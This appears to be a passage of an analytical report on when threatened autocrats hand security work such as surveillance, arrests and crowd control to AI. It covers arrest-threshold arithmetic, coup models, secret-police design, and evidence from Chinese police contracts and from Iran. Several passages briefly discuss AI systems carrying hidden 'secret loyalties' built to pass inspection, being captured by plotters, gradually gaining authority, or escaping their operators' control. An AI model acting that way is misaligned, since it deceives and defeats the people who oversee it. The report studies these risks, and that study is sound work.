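| Everyone else | About 10,000 | About 990,000 | 999,990 |

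The system flags nearly every threat, but only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is dangerous. The police can either ignore the list, in which case the ruler has wasted his money, or arrest everyone on it and detain one resident in a hundred.

Whether mass arrests are worth it for him depends on how he weighs the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is a real threat, M the cost to the ruler of leaving a real threat free and F the cost of arresting an innocent person. He gains from arresting everyone on the list if

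pM > (1 − p)F.

If the chance p that a suspect is a real threat is about one in a thousand, arresting him makes sense only if missing a threat would harm the ruler about a thousand times as much as a wrongful arrest. A ruler who thinks one missed plotter could kill him may believe it would. But if he also fears mass protests, each wrongful arrest is more dangerous too, because it may set one off. If insecurity doubles the harm from both kinds of mistake, the rule for whom to arrest stays the same, but every mistake hurts him twice as much. A threatened ruler may therefore be no better able to choose a threshold for arrest than a safe one, and a bad choice would hurt him more.

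He could have people check the list before anyone acts on it. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and review. A system that acts alone is fast and covers everyone, but it turns a small error rate into thousands of wrongful arrests. Human review prevents some of these but creates a backlog. If each of the 10,000 cases took half an hour, a weekly scan would keep 125 analysts busy full time. Most states could afford this, but the ruler would again depend on people who can shirk or protect their friends, which is what he wanted to escape. The error rate therefore pushes him back from level 3 of delegation to level 2.

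Better systems can help. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, which is too strong if it means otherwise. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 instead of one in 100, about half the people on the list would be real threats. Two further checks, each as accurate as the original system, would do even better, cutting the 10,000 false alarms to 100 and then to one, if their mistakes were independent. But their mistakes seldom would be, since the checks would use much the same records about the same people. Citizens would also avoid certain words or routes once they learned that these attract attention, and the system would go on searching for signs that its targets no longer give.

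A smaller group also produces fewer false alarms. Among 1,000 officers who include ten plotters, the same system would flag about ten plotters and ten loyal officers. But 99 per cent accuracy is improbable because a ruler has few past plots on which to train such a system, and wrongly accusing loyal officers is dangerous because they are armed.

China's pandemic controls show how a government can swing between the two mistakes. Local officials enforced strict rules for nearly three years and wrongly confined many people. In November 2022, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of the rules since the outbreak began, while the police detained some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash". The economy was also under strain, and the Health Code was hardly a sophisticated AI system,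 so prediction errors alone may not have forced the reversal. Still, the episode suggests that an automated rule can cause the unrest a ruler is trying to prevent.

Errors may also become more common when the ruler most needs the system to work. Frightened citizens feign loyalty, so their data contain little information about real dissent, and a system trained on them performs worse. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* reprints his summary of a test that combined an AI experiment with a data set on censorship in China. The AI was less accurate at censoring when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. The drop in accuracy was larger in crises, when people reveal their true preferences.

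More data does not easily solve this, since the same cautious people produce it. Yang finds, however, that the existence of the free world can improve an autocrat's censorship software, presumably because people there still write openly about subjects he wants to suppress. In the earlier *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained word embeddings on Baidu Baike, a Chinese-language encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, and on Chinese Wikipedia, which is uncensored but regularly blocked in China. Word embeddings represent each word by numbers based on the words that appear near it. The two sets associated very different adjectives with ideas such as democracy, freedom and collective action, and Yang and Roberts traced how these differences affected software that used the embeddings.

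Yang tested censorship, not arrests or riot control, so applying his result to the police is an inference. Cameras that recognise known faces should be less affected than software that predicts loyalty, because people's faces do not change when they decide to speak out. Where the result does apply, it weakens a threatened ruler's main reason to use machines, since the software may fail in a crisis just as his personnel may.

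### Which risks can a ruler see in advance?

Only the risks a ruler perceives can make him hold back, and some are much easier to see than others. The risk that a foreign supplier will cut him off is the easiest to see. The June 2026 order was in the news worldwide, and a ruler's lawyers can check the contract to see who may suspend the service. But he can respond by changing suppliers, for instance by moving to an open Chinese model, so this risk may affect where he gets his AI more than how much he lets it decide.

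Rulers can easily imagine capture but will find it hard to detect. Autocrats have long experience of disloyal guards, and a ruler who divides his army into rival forces will readily suspect his engineers. But he cannot see a secret loyalty, because its maker has designed it to pass inspection. He may then hold back from a sound system out of habitual suspicion, or trust a compromised one because it passed every test. Loss of control is less familiar to him. He can read about the 2026 incidents, but the people selling him police software will say that a foreign company's failed experiment is irrelevant to it, and he has to decide whether they are right.

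Errors are probably the hardest to see. A trial in a quiet month can measure how often cameras recognise known faces, but Yang's result implies that software that judges dissent would do better in such a trial than in a crisis. Officials can hide complaints about wrongful arrests, and nobody notices a missed threat until it is carried out. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that vendors overstate the reliability of their products and that precise-looking output tempts leaders to mistake measurement for knowledge. The political scientist Henry Farrell and two co-authors go further in a Foreign Affairs article, quoted in MediaPost's *The decline of western civilization optimized*, arguing that AI can reinforce an autocracy's own "ideologies and fantasies". A ruler in that position would see his own beliefs confirmed and take this as a sign that the system worked.

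## Does it matter whether the threat comes from the street or the palace?

The arguments for and against delegating security work to AI apply differently depending on whom a ruler fears. One who fears a crowd mainly needs someone to keep control of the streets, while one who fears his generals also has to consider who would control the AI systems, because a system that could protect him from the army could also help the army remove him.

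### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists have long studied this problem in armies and call it the guardianship dilemma. It seems to follow that a ruler with more dangerous enemies needs a stronger army and so runs a greater risk of a coup.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a grave threat makes the ruler's job less attractive, because a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies. Syria had at least eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970, and each new government still had to face Israel. When soldiers overthrew Mali's president in March 2012, the Tuareg rebellion in the north continued.

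In their model, a ruler gives a general an army of strength x, which is the general's competence multiplied by his resources. The ruler's own guard has strength 1 and the outside threat has strength T. The general defeats the guard with probability x/(x + 1) and the outside threat with probability x/(x + T). If he stays loyal and defeats the threat, he keeps his privileges, which are worth a share b of what a ruler enjoys. If he stages a coup, he pays a cost d and gets everything, provided he wins both fights. He therefore stays loyal if

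b × x/(x + T) ≥ x/(x + 1) × x/(x + T) − d.

McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25 and d at 0.30 in their plots, and compare a threat of strength 1 with one of strength 4. With an army of strength 4, the general's choice works out as follows:

| Outside threat | Chance of defeating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| 4 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.10 | Loyalty |

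The same army is loyal when the threat is large but not when it is small. A ruler who knows that the threat is small can protect himself by cutting the army's strength to about 2.2, where the general no longer gains from a coup. This lowers the ruler's chance of defeating the threat from 80 to 69 per cent. McMahon and Slantchev find that coups never happen in the model when the ruler knows how large the threat is.

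Coups become possible when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who is almost sure that he faces a threat of strength 4 will build an army of about that strength, and if the threat is really 1, the general will turn on him. If he is almost sure that the threat is 1 and it is really 4, his army will be loyal but have only about a 35 per cent chance of defeating it. Overestimating the threat is worse for the ruler than underestimating it.

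The outside threat in the model can be foreign or domestic, so a crowd counts as one. In support, McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups are less likely when a country is at war or in an international crisis. But officers at war also have fewer opportunities to plot, which could produce the same pattern. The argument is also weaker for crowds than for foreign armies. A general who overthrows the ruler during an invasion still has to fight the invaders, but if protesters only want the ruler gone, the general can end the protests by removing him.

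These results have three consequences for AI. First, a dangerous foreign enemy or a determined rebellion should make it less tempting to capture the ruler's AI system, because anyone who uses it to seize power also inherits his enemies. A ruler threatened mainly by ambitious colleagues does not have this protection.

AI could also change what the ruler knows. McMahon and Slantchev find that the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat gets closer to the army's. Surveillance software that reports directly to him could narrow that gap, even if it only detects threats. However, thousands of false alarms could lead him to mistake a small threat for a large one, and he might then build an army strong enough to overthrow him.

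The design of the system matters too. The model assumes that whatever helps an army against outsiders helps it equally in a coup, but McMahon and Slantchev accept that submarines and fighter jets may be exceptions. Software that counts people in a square may be another, since it is useful against protesters but of little help in seizing a palace. A system that directs armed robots or controls the palace gates would be useful for both.

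Scholars disagree about whether a ruler should want competent guardians. Egorov and Sonin expect weak rulers to give up competence for loyalty. McMahon and Slantchev reply that a ruler does better to hire the most competent general and give him fewer resources, because the ruler has to pay for resources but not for competence. In Jack Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022), soldiers can be disloyal either by staging a coup or by failing to defend the ruler against outsiders, and rulers choose competent armies only in narrow conditions. A competent army is of little use to a ruler if it would rather make a deal with his opponents than fight them. Machines would not make such a deal themselves, so the risk would lie with their operators.

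Some regimes ease the dilemma without any technology. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded in rebellion are unusually durable because their leaders share power with the commanders who fought beside them. Years of fighting together give each side reason to believe the other's promises. A ruler who shares power this way has less need for machines to guard him from his army, and installing them might damage the arrangement.

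### Secret police for coups and for crowds

Rulers faced a similar choice when they organised their secret police. Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that autocrats face a "coercive dilemma" because the organisation that best prevents coups is bad at managing popular unrest. To prevent coups, a ruler divides the work among rival agencies and recruits from a narrow group that he trusts. Saddam Hussein's Iraq, for example, had several intelligence agencies and four separate armed formations, with no authority to coordinate them. Managing unrest requires one organisation with clear authority and informers throughout society, such as East Germany's Stasi.

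In the book's *Conclusion* (2016), Greitens reports that autocrats build these institutions around whichever threat they think is greater when they come to power. What they inherit from earlier regimes or learn from foreign patrons rarely determines the design. South Korea, for example, had competing agencies under Park Chung-hee but a unitary system under his successor, Chun Doo-hwan. Rulers can also change the design while in power, as Augusto Pinochet did in Chile in 1977 when he replaced a fragmented system with a unitary one.

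Greitens's cases predate modern AI, but they suggest that a ruler who fears crowds will find AI easier to adopt than one who fears coups. AI surveillance works best on merged records, and the secret police of a ruler who fears crowds already pool what they know. A ruler who fears coups has deliberately kept his agencies apart, so they compete, withhold information and report on one another. If he merges their records so that one system can search them, whoever runs that system will have an overview he has tried to keep to himself. He could instead give each agency its own system, but each system would then have only part of the evidence.

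A ruler who fears crowds may also save more labour by automating, because a service that watches a whole population has far more work to automate. By Greitens's figures, East Germany had one security officer for every 166 people, or one for every 67 counting informants, and Taiwan had one for every 132. Iraq had one for every 5,090. Joseph Wright, a political scientist at Pennsylvania State University, complains that Greitens does not give sources for these numbers, so small differences between them mean little. But a gap of more than thirty to one probably isn't due to counting errors.

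Wright's comments appear in Feaver, Brooks and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (2019), a set of reviews of the book. Another reviewer, Risa Brooks, doubts that rulers have to choose between the two designs. Hosni Mubarak prevented coups in Egypt for three decades through a bargain with the army, without fragmenting his security forces. Some communist governments in Eastern Europe also avoided coups with a centralised security apparatus, partly because party officials watched it closely. Greitens could answer that these rulers had little fear of a coup, but Brooks points out that this may be because their methods worked.

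The communist example is especially relevant because software could do much of what those party officials did. If close monitoring can prevent coups in a centralised service, a ruler who fears his generals can merge his agencies' records and monitor the people who use them, rather than keep the agencies and their data apart. But he still needs someone he trusts to do the monitoring, a job the communist rulers could leave to their party.

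### A model of the choice

A simple model can show when fear of a popular uprising or a palace coup would lead a ruler to hand security work to AI. The model is original to this report, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Let m be the ruler's yearly risk of falling to mass unrest and c his yearly risk of falling to a coup. AI removes a share e_m of the unrest risk and a share e_c of the coup risk, but it also adds two new risks. The risk of capture is k × c, which grows with c because the people most likely to take over the system are those who would otherwise stage a coup. The risk of losing control of the system is fixed at a, whoever the ruler's enemies are.

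Delegation makes the ruler safer if the risk it removes, after subtracting capture, exceeds the risk of losing control:

e_m × m + (e_c − k) × c > a.

Suppose AI removes 40 per cent of the risk from unrest and 30 per cent of the risk from coups, so e_m is 0.4 and e_c is 0.3. Let k be 0.5 and a be 2 per cent. Three rulers would then face these choices:

| Ruler | Unrest risk (m) | Coup risk (c) | Net risk removed, before a | Total risk without AI | Total risk with AI |
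|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears the street | 10% | 2% | 3.6% | 12% | 10.4% |
| Fears the palace | 2% | 10% | −1.2% | 12% | 15.2% |
| Secure | 1% | 1% | 0.2% | 2% | 3.8% |

Only the ruler who fears the street should delegate security work to AI. The ruler who fears the palace is in just as much danger, but AI would make his position worse even if nobody could lose control of it. The secure ruler would gain a little from the system, but not enough to justify a 2 per cent risk of losing control of it. So to predict what a ruler with a 12 per cent chance of falling this year will do, we also need to know whom he fears.

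For the ruler who fears the palace, the effect of insecurity depends on whether AI prevents more coups than it enables. In the example it enables more, since k is larger than e_c, so each extra point of coup risk makes delegation less attractive. Suppose instead that the system removes 60 per cent of the coup risk (e_c = 0.6) and adds only 20 per cent through capture (k = 0.2). The net risk removed is then 4.8 percentage points, so he delegates and his total risk falls from 12 to 9.2 per cent. In this case, more fear of a coup would make him keener to delegate. With the other numbers unchanged, he delegates whenever e_c exceeds k by more than 0.12.

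Nobody has measured these shares, but the type of system should affect them. Software that searches officers' messages for signs of a plot could remove a good deal of coup risk, particularly if it finds plotters before they recruit anyone. Robots at the palace gates may remove less, since they lack the personal stake that leads a presidential guard to resist a coup. A ruler could reduce k by dividing control, for instance by requiring two rival agencies to approve any change to the software. This would slow the system down, and it would fail if the two agencies began cooperating.

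The ruler who fears the street can worry much less about capture. Even if k doubled to 1, so that capture added as much risk as all his existing coup plotters, the net risk removed would be 2.6 per cent and he would still delegate. His decision depends mostly on whether the system works against crowds. If e_m fell from 0.4 to 0.2, because frightened citizens hide what they think or the robots fail in a riot, the net risk removed would be 1.6 per cent and he would not delegate.

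### The effect of a short time horizon

In the model, loss of control is a danger this year, but it may take longer to appear. A system might gain authority gradually, or the police might forget how to work without it. A ruler who expects to have lost power before control is lost has less reason to worry about it.

Suppose that delegating security work to AI today creates a 2 per cent risk that the ruler will be brought down in five years, if he is still in power then. He should multiply that risk by his chance of surviving until then, which is (1 − r)⁵ if his yearly risk of falling is r. A ruler with a 20 per cent yearly risk has about a 33 per cent chance of lasting five years, so the 2 per cent risk counts as about 0.7 per cent. For a more secure ruler, with a 2 per cent yearly risk, it counts as about 1.8 per cent, nearly three times as much.

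This gives threatened rulers a reason to accept dangerous systems even if those systems are no better at protecting them. But it doesn't affect all of them equally. In the first version of the model, the ruler who feared the palace would not have delegated even if a were zero, because capture alone made the system not worth adopting.

A short horizon would change his decision only if capture, like loss of control, were slow to arrive. With a 12 per cent yearly risk, he has about a 53 per cent chance of lasting five years. If both capture and loss of control took that long, the net risk removed would be about 1.2 per cent and the discounted loss-of-control risk about 1.1 per cent, so he would narrowly prefer to delegate. Capture might take five years if an engineer has built a secret loyalty into the system and waits to use it, but a colonel who is already plotting will act sooner.

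Benefits that take years to arrive also lose value. If a city-wide surveillance network takes three years to build, a ruler with a 20 per cent risk of losing power each year has only about a 51 per cent chance of still being in power when it is ready. He should prefer something he can buy and switch on within months, such as software for the cameras he already has. A secure ruler can build slowly, or wait until someone else has found the faults.

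The calculation also assumes that the ruler cares only about his own time in office. If he wants his son or his party to rule after him, a disaster in five years matters to him even if he has left office by then.

### Misjudged threats, partial delegation and early coups

The model assumes that the ruler knows his risks accurately, which no real ruler does. Suppose that his true risks are 2 per cent from unrest and 10 per cent from a coup, but he believes the reverse. With the first set of numbers for AI, he delegates because he expects his total risk to fall from 12 to 10.4 per cent, but it rises to 15.2 per cent. A ruler could plausibly make this mistake because crowds are easier to see than plotters.

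A ruler may also misjudge how well his existing forces would protect him. Dragu and Gieczewski point out that crises that fully test a regime's forces are rare, and that a ruler whose forces fail is likely to lose power before he can fix them. The security budget is a poor guide to how well he is protected, since more corruption can lead him to spend more and get less protection. He may therefore see no need for AI until his police have already failed.

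The model also allows only full delegation or none, but a real ruler can hand over some functions and keep others. Suppose the ruler who fears the palace uses AI only to monitor street cameras and leaves all decisions to people. This might remove a fifth of his unrest risk, or 0.4 percentage points, while adding almost no capture risk and a loss-of-control risk of only 0.1 per cent. He would be better off, even though full delegation would harm him. A secure ruler might buy the same system, since it would remove 0.2 percentage points of his risk.

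Finally, the ruler's rivals in the model do nothing while he installs the system. Officers who expect software to expose them, or robots to replace them, have a reason to act before the system works. Wright makes this objection to Greitens's theory in Feaver and colleagues' roundtable. In Greitens's theory, rulers respond to a high risk of a coup by reorganising their security forces, which have no way to retaliate. Wright cites research by Jun Koga Sudduth, which found that rulers are instead more likely to coup-proof when the risk of a coup is low, because antagonising their officers is then less dangerous.

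He finds a hint of this in one of Greitens's own cases. The main evidence that Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines feared a coup is a diary entry from April 1972, but Marcos had begun to reorganise his security forces before then. His fear may have been a result of the reorganisation as well as a cause. But he may have been afraid for years before he wrote about it, so the entry doesn't establish which came first.

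Early retaliation could outweigh a large benefit. If the model assumes AI works well against coups, the ruler who fears the palace lowers his yearly risk by 2.8 percentage points. If installing the system doubled his coup risk for one year, from 10 to 20 per cent, he would need nearly four years to offset that increase. To reduce the risk of retaliation, he might install the system in secret, start with monitoring that officers would not notice, or wait for a calm period.

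A ruler who automates his palace security because he fears a coup may wait to do it until a year when a coup is unlikely. A researcher who compared calm years with dangerous ones would then wrongly conclude that insecurity had slowed him down. A ruler who fears protests has less reason to wait, because protesters are less likely than officers to know what he is installing and less able to stop it.

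## Do governments buy more AI after unrest?

A ruler who fears protests has less reason to wait for calm before installing AI than one who fears a coup, so his purchases should rise soon after unrest. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested this with Chinese police contracts and with international sales of surveillance technology. Both times they found that governments bought more AI around periods of unrest. But the governments bought surveillance equipment, which leaves the decisions to officials.

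### Police contracts in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched unrest in China with government contracts. The data on unrest came from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. It contained 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, consisting of protests, demands (such as for a change of policy) and threats (such as to boycott).

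To measure purchases, Beraja and colleagues searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those awarded to any of 7,837 Chinese firms making facial-recognition AI. Public security agencies, such as police departments and border control, had signed 28,023 of the matching contracts. In August 2018, for instance, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial-recognition system to cover at least 30 million people. Because the researchers identified contracts by supplier, and some suppliers also make hardware, some of the contracts may have been for more ordinary equipment.

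Comparing restless places with quiet ones would be misleading, since large, rich cities may have more protests and also buy more technology. The study instead follows each prefecture, the level of government below a province, from one quarter of the year to the next:

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls.

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between prefectures, and the quarter effect removes changes that affect the whole country, such as the steady growth in AI contracts since 2013. So β measures whether a prefecture buys more AI than usual after more unrest than usual. The controls account for local income, population and government revenue.

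Beraja and colleagues estimate β at about 0.20, with both unrest and purchases measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely a quantity varies). Using the averages in their paper, about 18 extra unrest events in a prefecture lead to 0.7 extra contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts. That is about one extra contract for every 27 extra events. If the effect is proportional, an average amount of unrest accounts for only about 5 per cent of the contracts in an average quarter, so the police would have bought most of this AI anyway. These conversions are rough because the paper's table of averages implies about 19,800 unrest events, more than twice the number in its text.

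The timing suggests that the police were reacting to unrest. Purchases were only slightly higher than usual in the quarters before the unrest, jumped one quarter after it, and then fell back. If the police had expected trouble, or if fast-growing cities had been buying more AI all along, more of the increase should have come earlier.

### Weather as a test of cause

Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. For example, a large factory might close, and its workers might protest just as the city government starts spending on technology to attract new employers. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects unrest but should not affect police purchases in any other way.

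The researchers began with 18 weather measurements, including rain, wind and visibility. They combined these with one another and with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China on the same day, because weather makes little difference when nobody wants to protest. A statistical procedure called LASSO then selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest, giving the most weight to thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. The researchers then estimated how purchases responded to the part of the unrest that these combinations predicted.

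The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38, but these figures come from a single random division of the data. Across 100 different divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, much closer to the estimate that didn't use the weather.

Bad weather could also affect purchases directly, for instance by damaging cameras that the police then replace, or by reducing tax revenue. But weather on its own, without unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases, and controlling for local revenue made almost no difference. Protests elsewhere could also frighten some police forces into buying AI before they face any unrest themselves. This is harder to rule out, because the quarter effect removes it only if police across the country are equally alarmed.

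If the method works, officials buy AI even after unrest that was partly caused by chance. Beraja and colleagues suggest that officials either cannot tell what caused a protest or worry that any protest makes the next one more likely.

### More cameras, less unrest

Unrest also led the police to buy more high-resolution surveillance cameras, and this increase was larger than the increase in AI:

| Purchases per prefecture per quarter | Average | Extra after a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest | The same, using the weather |
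|---|---|---|---|
| AI contracts | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Surveillance cameras | 2,118 | About 5,500 | About 7,500 |

Officials might buy AI after a protest merely to show their superiors that they are doing something. Beraja and colleagues argue that camera purchases are evidence against this explanation, since facial recognition needs the images cameras provide. This is only partly convincing, because new cameras are also a very visible sign of action.

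The AI seems to have worked, which is better evidence that it had a practical purpose. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so simply checking whether places with more AI had less unrest later would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead found that the kind of weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police already had more AI. A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a larger stock of AI and cameras together cut it by more than half. Cameras alone had no measurable effect.

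A placebo test suggests that police use of AI reduces unrest, rather than better government in the places that buy it. The test repeated the analysis with AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and public banks, and those purchases did not have a comparable effect. It did not examine whether unrest causes governments to buy AI.

The finding that AI reduces unrest is less secure than the finding about purchases. Its simplest version is only borderline statistically significant. It also depends on news reports, and police with tighter control of a city may be better at keeping protests out of the news, so part of the apparent fall in unrest could be a fall in reporting. However, Beraja and colleagues note that Chinese censors have generally not targeted local unrest and that counts from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, are very similar.

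This kind of success gives a government that fears crowds a reason to buy more detection software, but it also reduces the need for machines that make decisions or use force.

### Fewer recruits and more desk jobs

The closest thing to evidence in either study that AI replaces human workers is a change in police hiring. Beraja and colleagues collected job listings for local police departments and divided the posts into field jobs, such as street patrols, and office jobs. One year after a police force bought more AI, it hired fewer people, and a larger share of its recruits went into office jobs. The researchers attribute this to the software taking over some of the work of patrol officers while still needing office staff to analyse its output.

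The fall in hiring is small and uncertain. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI contracts is associated with about six fewer recruits the following year, compared with an average of 59 per prefecture. This estimate meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance, while the shift to desk jobs meets a stricter one.

They did not use the weather to study hiring, so they cannot rule out other causes as well as they could for the purchases. A police force that spends its budget on software may have less left for salaries, which would reduce hiring even if the software did none of the officers' work. But a shortage of money alone would not explain why the force hired relatively more people for desk jobs, so the software probably did at least some of the officers' work.

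Whether unrest caused the substitution is harder to establish. Beraja and colleagues show that unrest leads to AI purchases and that AI purchases go with less hiring, but the hiring result covers all police AI, most of which had little to do with unrest. Multiplying the two estimates suggests that a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest would leave a prefecture with about one fewer recruit. This figure is very rough, because one estimate uses quarterly data and the other annual data, but it suggests that unrest shifted little police work to AI in this way.

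The police's motive is also unclear. In theory, a threatened ruler wants machines because he doubts that his officers will obey, but the study doesn't measure obedience. A police chief who trusted his officers and wanted to save money would make the same choice. The loyalty argument would have more support if hiring had fallen most where officers had refused orders or stayed away from protests.

Even if distrust did play a part, hiring fewer police solves only part of a ruler's problem. The cuts fall disproportionately on recruits who would patrol the streets. A smaller street force has fewer officers who could refuse to confront a crowd, but it is also less able to control one, and facial recognition can't replace the missing officers. The figures cover only new recruits, so they do not show that any serving officer lost his job to a machine.

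### Surveillance imports in years of unrest

Chinese police purchases also helped create a product for other governments. Beraja and colleagues found that firms produced about ten more software products in the two years after winning their first police contract in a restless prefecture. These firms were about three times as likely to start exporting as firms whose first contract in such a prefecture was with another part of the government.

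In the April 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked who buys such products and when. They started with the sources behind a 2019 report by Steven Feldstein, then searched company websites, news reports and a financial database for more deals. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China accounted for 250 of them and the United States for 215.

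Their main analysis covers the 100 largest economies. It classes 52 of them as autocracies or weak democracies, using the Polity score, a rating of how democratic a country's institutions are. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to one of these countries than to a mature democracy, after allowing for national income, distance and its sales of other advanced technologies. The United States was no more likely to sell surveillance AI to these countries than to mature democracies.

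To study unrest, they compared each country with itself over time, as in the Chinese study. The table gives the change in a country's chance of buying surveillance AI from China when unrest rises by one standard deviation, in percentage points relative to the year before the unrest:

| Buyers | Two years before | Same year | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies and weak democracies | −2.5 | +7.3 | −2.4 | +0.7 |
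| Mature democracies | +2.1 | −5.5 | +0.9 | −0.8 |

The 7.3-point rise is only marginally distinguishable from chance, but it grows to between 9 and 10 points and becomes somewhat more reliable when the analysis allows for each country's own trend. This is a large effect for such a rare purchase. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 Chinese deals each over the 14 years, so the average country made a deal in at most about one year in six. None of the changes among mature democracies is distinguishable from chance.

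The small dip one year after unrest could mean that governments brought forward purchases they would have made anyway. In that case, unrest would change when they buy AI more than how much they buy. But the evidence for this is weak, because the dip shrinks and becomes indistinguishable from chance in the versions with more controls.

Annual data also make it hard to tell whether the unrest or the purchase came first. A government that signed a contract in January and faced protests in October would appear to have bought AI in a year of unrest. In their 2025 abstract, Beraja and colleagues describe the imports as "following domestic unrest", but the 2023 wording by Beraja, Kao and colleagues in an earlier draft of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, "in years of" unrest, fits the results better. They found no rise in purchases before the unrest, which makes it less likely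 that both were part of a longer trend. But the Chinese study, which uses quarterly data, is much stronger evidence that unrest comes first.

The measure of unrest is also very broad. For China, Beraja and colleagues counted only protests, demands and threats, but for the trade study they used twelve kinds of event, including sanctions, investigations, expressions of disapproval, fights and mass violence. Some of these would worry a ruler far more than others, and some need not involve crowds.

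The deals also include sales to private companies, some of which pass the technology on to the government. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for "smart city" systems, where governments are the explicit buyers. Purchases from China again rose by about 4 to 6 percentage points in years of unrest.

They found no such rise in purchases of other advanced technologies from China, or in Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction. They also found no reliable rise in purchases of American surveillance AI, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

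However, imports of Chinese weapons followed a pattern similar to that of surveillance AI. Threatened governments may therefore be buying whatever helps them keep control, including guns for their soldiers and police. If so, insecurity would increase spending on both AI and armed forces without shifting any work from people to AI. The trade study has no hiring data, so it cannot show whether the buyers also cut their police forces.

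Beraja and colleagues also found that only 1 of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese AI than the median during periods of high unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. The AI may have helped these regimes survive, but the numbers are tiny. A ruler determined to stay in power would buy more surveillance equipment but also rig more elections and arrest more opponents, so it is hard to know how much the AI contributed. Beraja and colleagues treat the imports and the decline of democratic institutions as joint results of a move towards tighter control.

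### From police purchases to a ruler's choice

Local agencies bought the AI in the Chinese study, and the main analysis leaves out contracts signed by the central and provincial governments. This excludes almost 40 per cent of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang, a region known for intense surveillance, because the provincial government signed them. A local police chief who faces a protest may fear for his career, but he has little reason to think that the regime will fall. He also does not face the ruler's agency problem in the same form, because he is one of the subordinates the ruler has to watch. His purchases are evidence about regime insecurity only if national leaders respond to threats to their rule the way local officials respond to local disorder.

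The trade study comes closer, because it compares whole countries and some of the unrest threatened governments directly. But it groups all autocracies with weak democracies, so it cannot show whether personalist rulers respond differently from party-based regimes. The Chinese data cannot either, because they come from a single party-based regime.

The conclusion is also limited because these governments bought facial recognition, which usually belongs to the lowest of the four levels of delegation. Neither study records how much authority the buyer gave the system.

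This is not evidence, however, that insecure governments held back. The Chinese contracts end in 2019 and the trade data in 2021, when suppliers had much less to offer than in 2026. A ruler could not have bought machines that decide whom to arrest and then make the arrests from a facial-recognition firm.

Neither study measures threats from the elite, such as coup plots, purges or quarrels within a ruling party. Capture is a smaller danger to rulers who fear mass protests, so we would expect purchases to rise after protests even if rulers who fear their generals avoid AI altogether. Similar data on coup attempts might not show whether they do. City police can order cameras through a public tender, but a ruler who wanted software to spy on his generals would probably keep the contract secret to avoid alarming them.

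## What have regimes in crisis actually handed over?

Purchasing records show what governments buy, but not who confronts the crowd or the mutineers when a regime is in danger. Iran, Russia and Myanmar have each faced such danger since 2021. In all three, it was people who used force, while AI mainly helped the police find suspects, often after the worst danger had passed.

### Iran's dress code after 2022

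In September 2022 a young woman, Mahsa Amini, died in the custody of Iran's morality police, who had arrested her over her headscarf. Nationwide protests followed. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that the government responded by installing AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. The cameras probably appealed to the government partly because fining women by text message avoids street arrests like the one that had set off the protests.

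Other tools followed over the next two years. In April 2024, Iran began using drones to look for uncovered women in Tehran and the south of the country, according to Iran International. The Journal's *Iran increasingly electronically surveils women looking for headscarf violations, UN report warns* reports that the authorities put facial recognition software at the entrance to Tehran's Amirkabir University. Police and vetted members of the public can also use a police app called Nazer to report uncovered women in vehicles. In September 2024 the police extended the app to cover ambulances, public transport and taxis, according to *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent*.

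Accounts differ on how much the software decides. The Insider reports that algorithms identify uncovered women, and that the system then issues fines, blocks bank accounts and sends court summonses without direct police involvement. The research group Raaznet describes something simpler. According to Biometric Update's *Iran marries surveillance infrastructure, national ID to control population*, Raaznet found that Iran lacks sophisticated facial recognition and makes up for it by combining ordinary cameras and informants with government databases. In a 2025 campaign the police traced women through number plates, vehicle ownership records and mobile phone data. These accounts put the tools at very different levels of delegation:

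| Tool | Who detects | Who decides on the penalty | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazer app | Police and vetted citizens | Police | None |
| Number-plate and phone records | Cameras or people, with databases supplying the name | Police | 1 at most |
| Facial recognition at the university gate | Software | Probably officials | 1 |
| Automatic penalties, as The Insider describes them | Software | Software | 4, but without physical force |

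Raaznet's account probably describes most of the enforcement better, since it names the databases involved and matches the UN's description of an app that depends on informers. Some fines may also be fully automatic, as speeding fines are in other countries.

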